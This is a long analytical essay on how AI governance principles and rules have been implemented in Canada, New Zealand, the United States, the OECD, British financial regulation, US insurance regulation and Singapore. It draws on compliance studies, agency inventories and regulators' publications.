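Departments must publish their assessments on the government's open data portal. In *AI Use by the US Government* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier considers this a more rigorous kind of disclosure than the American inventory of AI uses. He recommends even more strongly a 2016 French law that made algorithms that automate administrative decisions subject to public records requests and gave people notice and an appeal to a human reviewer.

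Canada's portal doesn't show how well departments comply, because it lists only the assessments they file. A short list could mean that few systems need an assessment or that officials have skipped the questionnaire. Since 2025 Canada has also had a public register of AI uses, so an auditor could check whether each registered system that helps make decisions about people has a matching assessment. Some gaps would be legitimate, since the directive covers administrative decisions and a tool that sorts satellite images makes none. Anyone could identify the remaining gaps as breaches. This check isn't possible in New Zealand, which has neither a register nor a duty to publish.

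### Nine principles and 45 requirements in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. It directed federal agencies to use AI that is lawful; performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. These nine principles are about as broad as the OECD's, but the order also contained rule-like duties, requiring each agency every year to list its uses of AI, publish the list, identify any uses that conflicted with the principles and plan how to fix them. Military, intelligence and independent regulatory agencies were exempt.

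Three researchers at Stanford checked what happened. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, went line by line through this order, an earlier one on AI leadership and the AI in Government Act of 2020, and found 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public records for evidence that agencies had met each one, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous. They could verify fewer than 40%. Their breakdown puts the share at about 27%, with 16% missed and 58% impossible to confirm either way. (The paper's summary table appears to swap the columns for met and missed, since it contradicts the text.)

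Agencies also did badly on the inventories. Of 220 agencies that the order might cover, 168 had published none, but many of those may have had no AI to report. The fairest test is the 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, and 23 of them (47%) had no inventory. The published inventories had gaps. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about its facial recognition system for travellers, but the system was missing from the inventory. The housing department reported no relevant uses, although the earlier study had found at least one.

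The 2019 order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan for AI regulation. Of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues judged likely to be covered, five had done so. The Department of Energy's plan complied only in form, with "None" in every section.

Agencies demonstrably failed to meet a concrete duty, so vague principles do not explain this record. "Publish an inventory by March 2022" is far more specific than "be transparent". But the order and its guidance left it unclear which agencies had to publish, whether an agency inside a department should file separately, which technologies counted as AI, and whether an agency with nothing to report had to say so. Each agency had to interpret these points for itself, as if it were applying a standard, and one that did nothing could always claim that the duty did not apply. The critics of short texts are right that vagueness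 makes it easier to avoid responsibility, but a detailed duty can have the same problem when its scope is unclear.

Researchers could also see these failures only because the duties were concrete. Nobody can count the agencies whose AI was insufficiently "understandable" in 2022, so the tally doesn't include breaches of the nine principles, though agencies may not have kept them. Lawrence and colleagues also blamed shortages of technical staff and committed leadership, which neither kind of text would fix. Agencies met duties with deadlines in the two executive orders more often than open-ended ones, but they missed all four duties with deadlines in the Act.

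Outside attention seems to have helped. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has special authority over the finances of nearly all the agencies known to have responded.

Compliance improved substantially under a 2024 OMB memo that required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of large agencies had filed a plan or declared that they used no AI, compared with the 12% that had published plans under the 2019 order. The two figures cover different groups of agencies, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but that difference does not easily explain an increase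 this large. Many of the plans lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 37 mentioned an internal AI governance body and 25 were writing guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards for it and 9 explained how those safeguards worked.

The number of agencies reporting their AI uses also rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. But the entries in these inventories need to be checked. When GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the two cybersecurity uses that the Department of Homeland Security had listed, it found that one wasn't AI.

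### The April 2026 deadline

The second Trump administration replaced the 2024 memo but kept much of its approach. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) set seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Agencies have to test a system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people an appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. They had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. These duties are much closer to controls than anything in the nine principles.

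The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had retired four others or moved them back to a stage before deployment. The completed fields show that the department did the paperwork, but not how carefully anyone tests the tools. The four withdrawals are better evidence that the requirements had an effect, because the department changed which systems it used, although it may also have had other reasons.

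NASA said it had complied, but according to its own inventory it had not finished monitoring protocols for its one high-impact system or completed an independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information on appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact systems. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, which freed them from the seven practices. Five departments (Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security) had posted no update and did not answer. FedScoop later reported that Homeland Security posted one in July.

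Some of the relabelling may be correct. AI is high-impact under the OMB memo only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety, and an office assistant's output may not be. But whether seven detailed duties apply depends on this legal standard, which each agency applies to itself. Agencies across the government reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025 and classed 12% as high-impact, compared with roughly 16% in the equivalent categories a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They listed another 110 uses that the memo presumes are high-impact but officials had decided were not. FedScoop found that Homeland Security made heavy use of this option.

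Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be closer to a rule, but it would also cover a great many harmless tools, which is presumably why OMB did not choose it.

The dispute became concrete in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued a memo on AI in hiring because it thought agencies were being "overly cautious". Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that the office considers tools that help evaluate applicants generally not high-impact. The office reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting a tool's result, the decision is based on the official's review. Quinn Anex-Ries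 of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clarity but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will plainly have a strong influence on who gets the job.

Whether Anex-Ries is right depends on what reviewers do in practice. If they rework the assessment from the evidence, the office's reading is correct. If they mostly accept the recommendation, applicants lose the testing and monitoring that might have caught a biased tool. Experts in the New Zealand review had warned about this, citing research on how people become complacent when they supervise automated systems.

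The Small Business Administration also had to decide whether a system was high-impact, in this case a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers said the pilot was not, although it could flag loans as fraudulent, and the agency's inspector general disagreed. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. New Zealand had no equivalent of the inspector general to dispute such a judgement.

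OMB also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for a specific system, after a written assessment, if meeting it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson 2026) reports that the department's October 2026 directive goes much further, allowing its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in it, including the bans on prohibited uses. Braithwaite worried about advisers hunting for gaps between rules, but in this case the drafters wrote the gap into the directive themselves.

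### Why the three records are hard to compare

Canada's text is the most detailed of the three and New Zealand's the shortest, but their results cannot show which form works better. Canada's directive is binding while New Zealand's charter is voluntary, so any difference could come from legal force rather than detail. Outside scrutiny may also matter, since the United States has inspectors general, an active Congress and reporters who phone 28 agencies after a deadline. The New Zealand review took place before ChatGPT existed, and the American deadline fell more than three years after its release, when agencies had far more AI to list. New Zealand's reviewers interviewed officials, who may have described their own work too favourably, while the Stanford teams searched for public documents and could not see work that agencies kept private.

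Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. NASA listed 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in its actual use. NASA had revised its reporting after changes in the requirements and feedback on its previous submission, and now included previously omitted research projects. The count rose mainly because the agency had a clearer view of what belonged on the list.

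A bank could therefore keep a transparency principle as broad as Microsoft's five words and still write down which systems it covers, who may exempt one, and where the exemption and its reasons will appear. These questions come up for every system, so by Kaplow's reasoning the bank should answer them once. But a good explanation for someone refused a mortgage has little in common with one for a customer asking about opening hours, so for explanations the bank would probably do better with a standard and a file of worked examples that staff can copy.

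## What governments did with the OECD AI principles

Canada, New Zealand and the United States have all signed up to the OECD Recommendation on AI, but their domestic rules are not necessarily a result of it. The OECD (2024), in its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, lists Canada's directive on automated decisions among the measures that implement the principles on transparency and safety. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, before the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May that year. The report also cites a French transparency law from 2016. Both measures fit the principles well, but the principles cannot have caused them.

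### How a Recommendation works

The OECD cannot penalise governments that ignore the principles, so it relies on peer pressure. Governments commit to the principles in public, report on what they have done and read one another's reports. A ministry with nothing to report may act to avoid embarrassment.

When the Council adopted the Recommendation, it told its digital policy committee to monitor progress and report back within five years. The OECD has surveyed national officials about their countries' AI policies since 2020, and now invites them to respond twice a year. It asks for details such as each policy's description, budget and target group, and puts the answers in a public database, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory.

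Governments also help write the reports about themselves. For the first one, national delegates commented on the drafts and proposed amendments before their committee approved the text. The 2024 report mentions that some adherents gave no examples of publicising the principles, but it doesn't name them, so other governments can hardly shame them for it.

### What the stocktaking reports counted

The OECD has published three reports on how the principles have been implemented. *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021) covered the five recommendations to governments, such as those on research funding and skills, and gave much less attention to the principles for AI itself. *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on* (October 2023) covered all ten principles. The OECD sent the third report to ministers in 2024,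 meeting the five-year deadline.

| Report | What it counted | Who supplied the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Policies from more than 60 countries, plus 24 case studies | National officials, and experts who presented the case studies |
| 2023 | Initiatives in the database as of May 2023 | National officials |
| 2024 | 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions | National officials, plus a questionnaire to government delegates |

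National AI strategies are the most visible change. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents had one, compared with only a few countries in 2017. But several of the best-known strategies are older than the Recommendation. Canada, Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom started theirs around 2017, and France and Germany published theirs in 2018. China, which is not an adherent, published its own in July 2017.

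Governments organised oversight in four main ways. Some gave the job to an existing ministry, and at least ten countries divided it among several. Others created a new body, such as Singapore's National AI Office, appointed a council of expert advisers, or set up a committee on data ethics. Officials don't always mention the OECD when they explain why they did this. Lynne Parker, who headed the American AI office, told the OECD's expert group that support from the president and Congress was a key driver of her country's policy.

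Few governments had checked whether their strategies worked. In 2021 Galindo-Romero and colleagues named five countries and the European Commission as having published progress reports, which mostly listed accomplishments. Canada's counted 109 leading researchers recruited or retained and a 50% rise in foreign investment in information technology. These are sensible measures of an industrial policy, but they do not show whether Canadian AI systems had become fairer or easier to understand. Colombia came closer to tracking the Recommendation itself. Its plan matched government actions to the OECD recommendations they served, although a match does not show why the government acted. The 2021 report predicted that evaluation would spread as strategies matured. The 2024 report called it "still rare" and repeated the prediction in almost the same words.

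The 2024 report nevertheless concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. It found that evidence "indicates progress" on subjects including transparency, workers' skills and international co-operation. Some of this evidence is very broad. More than 300 initiatives counted towards the principle on inclusive growth and well-being, including a French scheme to help small firms adopt AI and Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing.

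Most adherents that answered the questionnaire said the Recommendation had helped them, for instance by guiding policy and aligning it with other countries'. The report gives response numbers for only two questions, both about generative AI, which drew 17 answers on its opportunities and 7 on its risks. If the other questions drew about as many, the adherents that reported a benefit were a minority of all 46.

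In the database, the adherents and the European Union reported 850 of the 1,020 initiatives, or about 18 each, while about 23 jurisdictions that had not signed the Recommendation reported the other 170, or about 7 each. This comparison is crude because most adherents are rich countries with larger AI budgets, and adherents have more reason to fill in the OECD's survey. A gap like this could appear even if the Recommendation had no effect.

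### An outside check on the database

For *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Susan Ariel Aaronson and a research assistant compared the 814 initiatives that 62 governments had listed in the database by August 2022 with information on national websites. Four were duplicates and about 30 were blank, which left 780. Governments said they had evaluated 48 of these, but Aaronson found only four evaluations. Of the other 44 entries, 27 had no link, eight linked to ordinary reports and three led to documents with no methodology. The remaining six led to error pages, websites without the evaluation or, in one case, a Japanese document that she could not translate.

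OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020 and that it might be too early to evaluate them. Aaronson answered that some had started decades ago. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, which sets out the detailed findings of the same study, mentions a Belgian research centre from 1984 and an Australian funding scheme from 1991. Aaronson used these cases to argue that governments had had plenty of time to evaluate. Because these initiatives predate the Recommendation, there is also good reason not to treat the database as a list of its effects.

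Her method could have missed some evaluations, because an official may not have uploaded a link. The OECD told her that some officials list everything their country does while others list much less. She also searched titles for words such as "trustworthy" and "ethical" to find initiatives concerned with trust, and found 41, or 5%. This search would miss Canada's directive, one of the strictest measures in the database, because its title has none of those words. The OECD placed 170 initiatives under its values-based principles, which still leaves about four in five listed only under other themes.

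### The definition of an AI system

The OECD's influence is easiest to trace in its definition of an AI system, which is part of the Recommendation but not one of the ten principles. The EU negotiated its AI Act, a binding law, while the OECD was revising this definition, so the drafts can be compared by date.

| Date | Text | Whose objectives the system pursues | What its outputs influence |
|---|---|---|---|
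| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation | "human-defined" | "real or virtual environments" |
| April 2021 | European Commission's proposal for the AI Act | "human-defined" | the environments it interacts with |
| June 2023 | European Parliament's amendments | "explicit or implicit" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| November 2023 | Revised OECD Recommendation | "explicit or implicit" | "physical or virtual environments" |
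| 2024 | AI Act as adopted | "explicit or implicit" | "physical or virtual environments" |

The Commission's proposal already shared some of the OECD's 2019 phrasing, but it covered only software built with techniques on an attached list, which included machine learning and statistical methods. The final Act dropped the list. Like the revised OECD text, it covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs. The change affects who must obey the law, because the Act does not apply to systems that fall outside its definition.

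This wording probably moved in both directions between the OECD and the EU. The Parliament used two of the new phrases almost five months before the OECD Council adopted them, and the European Commission takes part in the OECD's work. According to the 2024 report, the OECD replaced "real" with "physical" partly to align with "other international processes".

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, used the revised definition in its binding convention on AI, which negotiators finished drafting in March 2024. They also adopted a new definition of an AI system's life cycle that the OECD had only proposed at that point.

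Shared themes are weaker evidence of influence than shared wording. Galindo-Romero and colleagues describe most countries' guidelines for trustworthy AI as largely in line with the OECD principles, and their examples include the European Commission's ethics guidelines. But the Commission's expert group published a draft in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its text. The Commission's group and the OECD were working on the same problems at the same time, which is enough to explain the resemblance.

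Some governments do acknowledge drawing on the principles themselves. The 2024 report says that the British white paper and an Israeli draft policy based their principles on the OECD's, and that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye used them in national strategies. These links are plausible, but the immediate result in both Britain and Israel was another non-binding principles document.

### From principles to instruments for companies

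Adherents told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such general principles into practical measures. They asked for more detailed guidance, including on due diligence by companies. The OECD has since produced more specific instruments, two of them for organisations that build or use AI.

In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework, essentially a long questionnaire about how an organisation manages risk. It is based on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, endorsed in December 2023 as part of their Hiroshima AI Process. The first analysis of the answers appeared in September 2025 and covered 20 organisations. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and the Japanese companies NTT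 and Fujitsu among them, and says that advisory, research and educational institutions also reported.

Many organisations described adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Larger technology firms generally had more advanced practices, especially for risks to society. Few organisations other than some large firms marked AI-generated content with watermarks or by other means. This last finding is fairly credible, because companies had no obvious reason to understate what they do.

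The more flattering findings are harder to trust because no independent body checks the answers. According to the analysis, many organisations are developing "increasingly sophisticated" methods, but this was the first round of reports, so there are no earlier ones to compare it with. Organisations that volunteer probably also have better practices than those that don't. A second round from the same participants would at least show whether their answers had changed.

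The second instrument is the OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI, published in 2026. It builds on the OECD's general approach to due diligence, in which a company writes responsible conduct into its policies, looks for harm it causes or contributes to, and acts to prevent or reduce that harm. The company then tracks the results, reports on them and helps repair any damage.

That general approach supports the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which have a complaints procedure that the AI Recommendation lacks. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines must each run a National Contact Point, an office where a trade union or campaign group can complain about a particular company. The office can offer mediation and publish a statement but cannot fine the company. Even so, it has to consider whether the company followed the Guidelines. The OECD's stocktaking of AI policy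 has no equivalent procedure for examining whether a particular government followed the Recommendation.

### A toolkit for governments

The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit for governments began with Costa Rica. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit* (2025), Marlon Avalos of the country's science ministry explains that Costa Rica had struggled to turn the principles into policy when it wrote its national strategy. He reasoned that if a stable and technically skilled country found this hard, others would too. The OECD planned an online self-assessment and a collection of practices from comparable countries, with workshops in Asia, Africa and Latin America to shape them. It has since launched the toolkit and, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*, plans to add sector-specific guidance and more policy examples.

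A government that uses the toolkit assesses itself, as New Zealand's agencies did with their risk matrix. Self-assessment is less of a concern with the toolkit, because a low score brings no extra duties and a ministry looking for gaps in its policy gains little from hiding them. The toolkit may not help much where the main obstacle is money or infrastructure. At the same forum, Anne Rachel Ng of Niger's information society agency pointed out that only 22% of Africans have broadband access.

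### What signing committed governments to

Giardini and Fritz (2024), who compare AI rules across countries, call the principles "a testament to international alignment on AI regulation". White & Case says that the principles of the OECD, the UN and the G7 should encourage consistency among members, "but in practice this does not seem to have worked". They disagree partly about what counts as alignment. Governments now share a vocabulary, including a legal definition of an AI system, but the EU has passed a detailed binding law while Britain and Israel rely on existing regulators.

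The best argument for a loose text is speed. The OECD adopted its Recommendation eight months after its experts first met. The Council of Europe set up a committee in September 2019 to examine whether a legal framework was feasible, and its negotiators finished the convention four and a half years later. Others could therefore borrow from the Recommendation while they were still drafting. An OECD treaty might have bound its parties more tightly, but it would almost certainly have taken longer and attracted fewer of them.

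Because the principles are loose, a government can also sign them without changing anything. Of the 46 adherents at the end of 2023, 38 were OECD members, so adherence often reflects membership of the organisation more than a new decision on AI policy. Russia endorsed the G20's version of the principles, but Aaronson found that it had reported no programmes to the OECD. The survey is also badly suited to finding cases where a government gave something up. It covers initiatives, budgets and target groups, so a ministry that refused to buy an opaque system because of the transparency principle would have no obvious place to report that.

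Countries that join late offer a better test of the principles' effect than the totals in the database. Saudi Arabia signed in June 2025, but by 2021 it already had an authority co-ordinating its national AI strategy, so neither can be an effect of signing. An evaluator could check whether Saudi agencies have become more likely since 2025 to tell people when they use AI in a decision about them, and whether agencies in similar countries that haven't signed have changed as much.

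## What happens when regulators issue principles to the firms they oversee

A regulator's principles may share their headings with an AI charter, but the firms they cover did not choose them and cannot drop them when they become inconvenient. If a bank's chat assistant fails to tell customers that it is a machine, the bank's regulator can ask why, and the bank has to answer. The OECD also publishes AI principles, but it cannot question the bank in this way.

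A regulator can ask for a firm's model records, interview the people who approved a system and compare the answers with those of other firms. In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, can also make a firm pay for an outside expert to report on a problem. American state insurance departments run market conduct exams, which check insurers' files to see how they have treated policyholders. These powers existed before any AI principles did. A regulator can therefore publish principles that have no legal force and still get firms to take them seriously, by using them to explain what a binding duty already requires.

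Supervision mostly happens in private, so outsiders see only the regulator's texts and any findings it publishes, usually without the names of firms. They can measure fairly well how long a regulator takes to turn a principle into an examinable requirement, meaning a text specific enough for an examiner to ask a firm to show that it complies.

### Britain's five principles

The 2023 white paper left it to regulators to apply its five principles, and in February 2024 the government asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. In response, most explained how far their existing powers reached. The medicines regulator also started a trial scheme for medical devices that use AI, and the energy regulator published guidance for energy companies a year later.

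The FCA published its plan, the *AI Update*, in April 2024, listing the existing rules that covered each of the five principles. For fairness and transparency it pointed mainly to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. For accountability it relied on the Senior Managers Regime, under which named executives answer personally for parts of the business. Customers who wanted to contest a decision could use the ordinary complaints procedure and then the Financial Ombudsman Service. In its table of British bodies' publications on AI, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the FCA's output created no new AI rules and that the existing rules apply.

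Principles were a natural choice for the FCA, whose rulebook already rests on a dozen short, binding ones, including one on treating customers fairly. A bank whose model wrongly refuses loans to vulnerable customers may be in breach even if no rule mentions AI. It cannot argue that the model falls outside a definition, as American agencies can when they decide that a system is not high-impact. But the firm has to work out what a good outcome means for each system. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* suggests that the Consumer Duty "could steer" firms towards telling customers about their use of AI, or towards making sure that it does not discriminate. That leaves a compliance officer who has to approve a chat assistant without a definite answer on whether the Duty calls for either.

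The FCA would probably have done much of its later work on AI without the white paper's five principles. According to Latham & Watkins' *The AI revolution*, it had already published a statement on big data in general insurance in September 2016 and, with the Bank of England, surveyed firms' use of machine learning in 2019. The principles did lead to public plans, all due by the same date, in which each regulator had to say which of its powers applied.

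### Firms ask what the rules mean

Firms soon asked for more guidance. In early 2025 the FCA held an AI Sprint, where participants discussed how AI should develop in finance. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* lists regulatory clarity first among the event's four themes, meaning areas where the FCA could explain how existing rules apply to AI. The FCA responded with more help for individual firms, including AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems with the regulator's support.

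The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm.

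Industry witnesses had complained to the MPs of nearly the opposite danger, that unclear regulation was having a "chilling effect on high-end AI adoption", as The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services* reports. The FCA's David Geale answered the first charge by saying that individuals were already "on the hook" for harm that AI caused to consumers. But this does little to address the industry's complaint. An executive who knows that she is personally responsible, but not what she has to understand about a supplier's model to meet that responsibility, has a good reason to decide against using it.

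The committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance before the end of 2026 on what the consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they are responsible for. It also wanted the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests for market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). It criticised the authorities for not using new powers to scrutinise the companies that sell AI and cloud services to banks, but did not ask for a new AI law for finance.

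The FCA kept its principles-based approach and added detail. The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which the FCA launched in January 2026, made seven recommendations and left the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the review called the existing framework a "credible foundation" but warned that mismatches could emerge as AI becomes more autonomous.

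On 19 October 2026, about ten weeks before the committee's deadline, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article by lawyers at Latham & Watkins, describes the FCA paper's three subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep services running when something fails. The lawyers advise firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to have evidence ready. The FCA had organised the paper around its own regimes, and the white paper's five headings had largely dropped out of the discussion. A month later the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence,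 and addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

### What the British supervisors found

The October paper drew on supervisory work, discussions with industry and the FCA's testing schemes. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind deployment. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to crack down on failings it detected at more than 200 companies. These firms are not a random sample. Those that volunteer for a testing scheme are probably more careful than most, while supervisors tend to visit firms they already worry about, so the sample is biased in both directions. Unclear accountability is still a striking finding, because the regulator's main answer to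 AI was that named individuals are accountable.

Suppliers are a particular weak point. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA held discussions with around 140 firms during 2025 and found that firms struggle to judge whether a supplier's AI fits their own limits on risk. The FCA published this finding in April 2026 without setting any new expectations.

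The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey that the Bank has run with the FCA, puts numbers on the problem. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, gives the main results:

- Third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important.
- 24% of firms say they understand these third-party systems in depth.
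- 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances that the systems are safe.
- Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

About 100 regulated firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be 16% or 32% rather than 24%, and firms have little reason to understate their understanding of their own systems. So most of them very likely rely on AI they do not understand well. An executive can be fully accountable for such a system on paper without having any means of checking it.

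### American insurance: five principles to four exhibits

US states regulate insurance, and their commissioners co-ordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In August 2020 the NAIC adopted a set of AI principles that drew on the OECD's. Under these principles, AI should be fair and ethical, accountable, compliant with the law, transparent, and secure, safe and robust. The principles cover insurers and their suppliers, and are explicitly not legally binding.

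The next step came more than three years later, in December 2023, when the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that each state's insurance department can issue under its own name. The bulletin reminds insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with the same laws on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination as any other decision, much as the FCA argued in Britain. But it goes further than the FCA did in 2024. It expects every insurer to keep a written programme for its use of AI, covering governance, risk management and suppliers. It also lists the documents the department may ask for in an investigation or examination, so insurers know which records to keep.

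A commissioner can issue a bulletin without waiting for the legislature, and about half the states had done so by 2025. Some states took a different approach, including Colorado, which passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination through insurers' use of outside data and algorithms, then wrote detailed regulations under it. Adoption of the bulletin is a better measure than a signature on the OECD Recommendation because the body that adopts it also employs the examiners, but it doesn't show that any examiner has asked for the documents. In spring 2026, the NAIC's working group on AI was still hearing a presentation on how to put the bulletin into practice, according to a meeting summary (NAIC, 2026).

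The working group proposed a tool for examiners in the summer of 2025. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes its four parts:

| Exhibit | What it asks the insurer for |
|---|---|
| A | How much it uses AI |
| B | How it governs the risks, as a narrative or a checklist |
| C | Details of its high-risk systems |
| D | Details of the data behind its models |

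Examiners can start with how much AI an insurer uses and move on to the other exhibits only where the answers worry them, so an insurer with two harmless tools doesn't have to complete the whole questionnaire. Exhibit B can be a checklist or a narrative, and the choice raises the same issues as the wider argument about short texts. A checklist lets an examiner compare many insurers quickly, but insurers can tick the boxes without much thought. That is harder in a narrative, because the insurer has to explain who can stop a system and how. A narrative also takes much longer to read, and examiners in different states may interpret it differently.

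Twelve states began piloting the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026. Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, expected the pilot to run until September and to inform how states examine insurers in the long term. The states use the tool in market conduct exams, financial exams and general inquiries, and discuss what they learn with one another, according to June working papers from the NAIC (2026).

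Insurers resisted the AI evaluation tool that the NAIC planned to pilot in 2026. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that the tool would need more drafts. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, presented it as a way to understand "what controls are in place" and stressed that regulators need not use it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told the regulators that the industry was united in seeing no need for a model law, but that it considered further guidance from them essential. NAIC minutes also record that when he asked whether the pilot would be compulsory, he was told that the association cannot bind the states, so each state decides.

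Insurers want to know what examiners expect without having those expectations written into statute. Critics could say, with some truth, that insurers want it both ways. But guidance is also easier to correct than statute, which matters to an insurer that expects the first version to contain mistakes.

The pilot has so far produced more information about the questions than about the insurers. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook*, written before the group's August meeting, describes a timetable in which company surveys ran until 30 September and a fifth version of the tool went out for comment that month. That left little time for published findings about insurers' conduct in 2026. The NAIC's earlier surveys mainly counted use. In its survey of car insurers, 88% of 193 companies were using AI or machine learning, planning to, or exploring it. Regulators need that information,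 but it does not show whether any insurer has kept the principles in the six years since they were issued.

### Singapore: building the tests first

In November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published 14 voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT. It had written them with financial firms. Under one of them, AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify it.

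This sentence doesn't specify how to measure a disadvantage or what would justify one, so a bank cannot test a model against it. In 2019 MAS therefore set up Veritas, a project in which banks, insurers and technology companies developed methods for checking AI systems against FEAT. The first results, in early 2021, covered fairness in credit scoring and customer marketing. Under these methods, the team that owns a model sets out the system's purpose and whom it could harm, examines the data and the model for bias, and measures any disadvantage. It then has to justify any use of personal attributes such as age or sex, and plan how to monitor the system in use. By 2023 the project had extended its methods to the other three FEAT subjects and released open-source software to support them.

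In a hypothetical example, a bank's model approves 80% of the men who would have repaid a loan and 72% of the women who would have. The method expresses a general worry about fairness as a gap of 8 percentage points. The bank still chooses the measure and decides how large a gap is acceptable. The method leaves a record, so an examiner could ask which measure the bank chose, how large the gap was and who accepted it.

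Banks could still ignore the principles and the methods, because both were voluntary. In 2024 MAS reviewed how a group of banks managed the risks of their AI models. That December it published its observations as good practices, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and rating each one by the damage it could do, and encouraged other institutions to follow them. Other banks could therefore see what to copy, but the public learned little about how many banks fell short.

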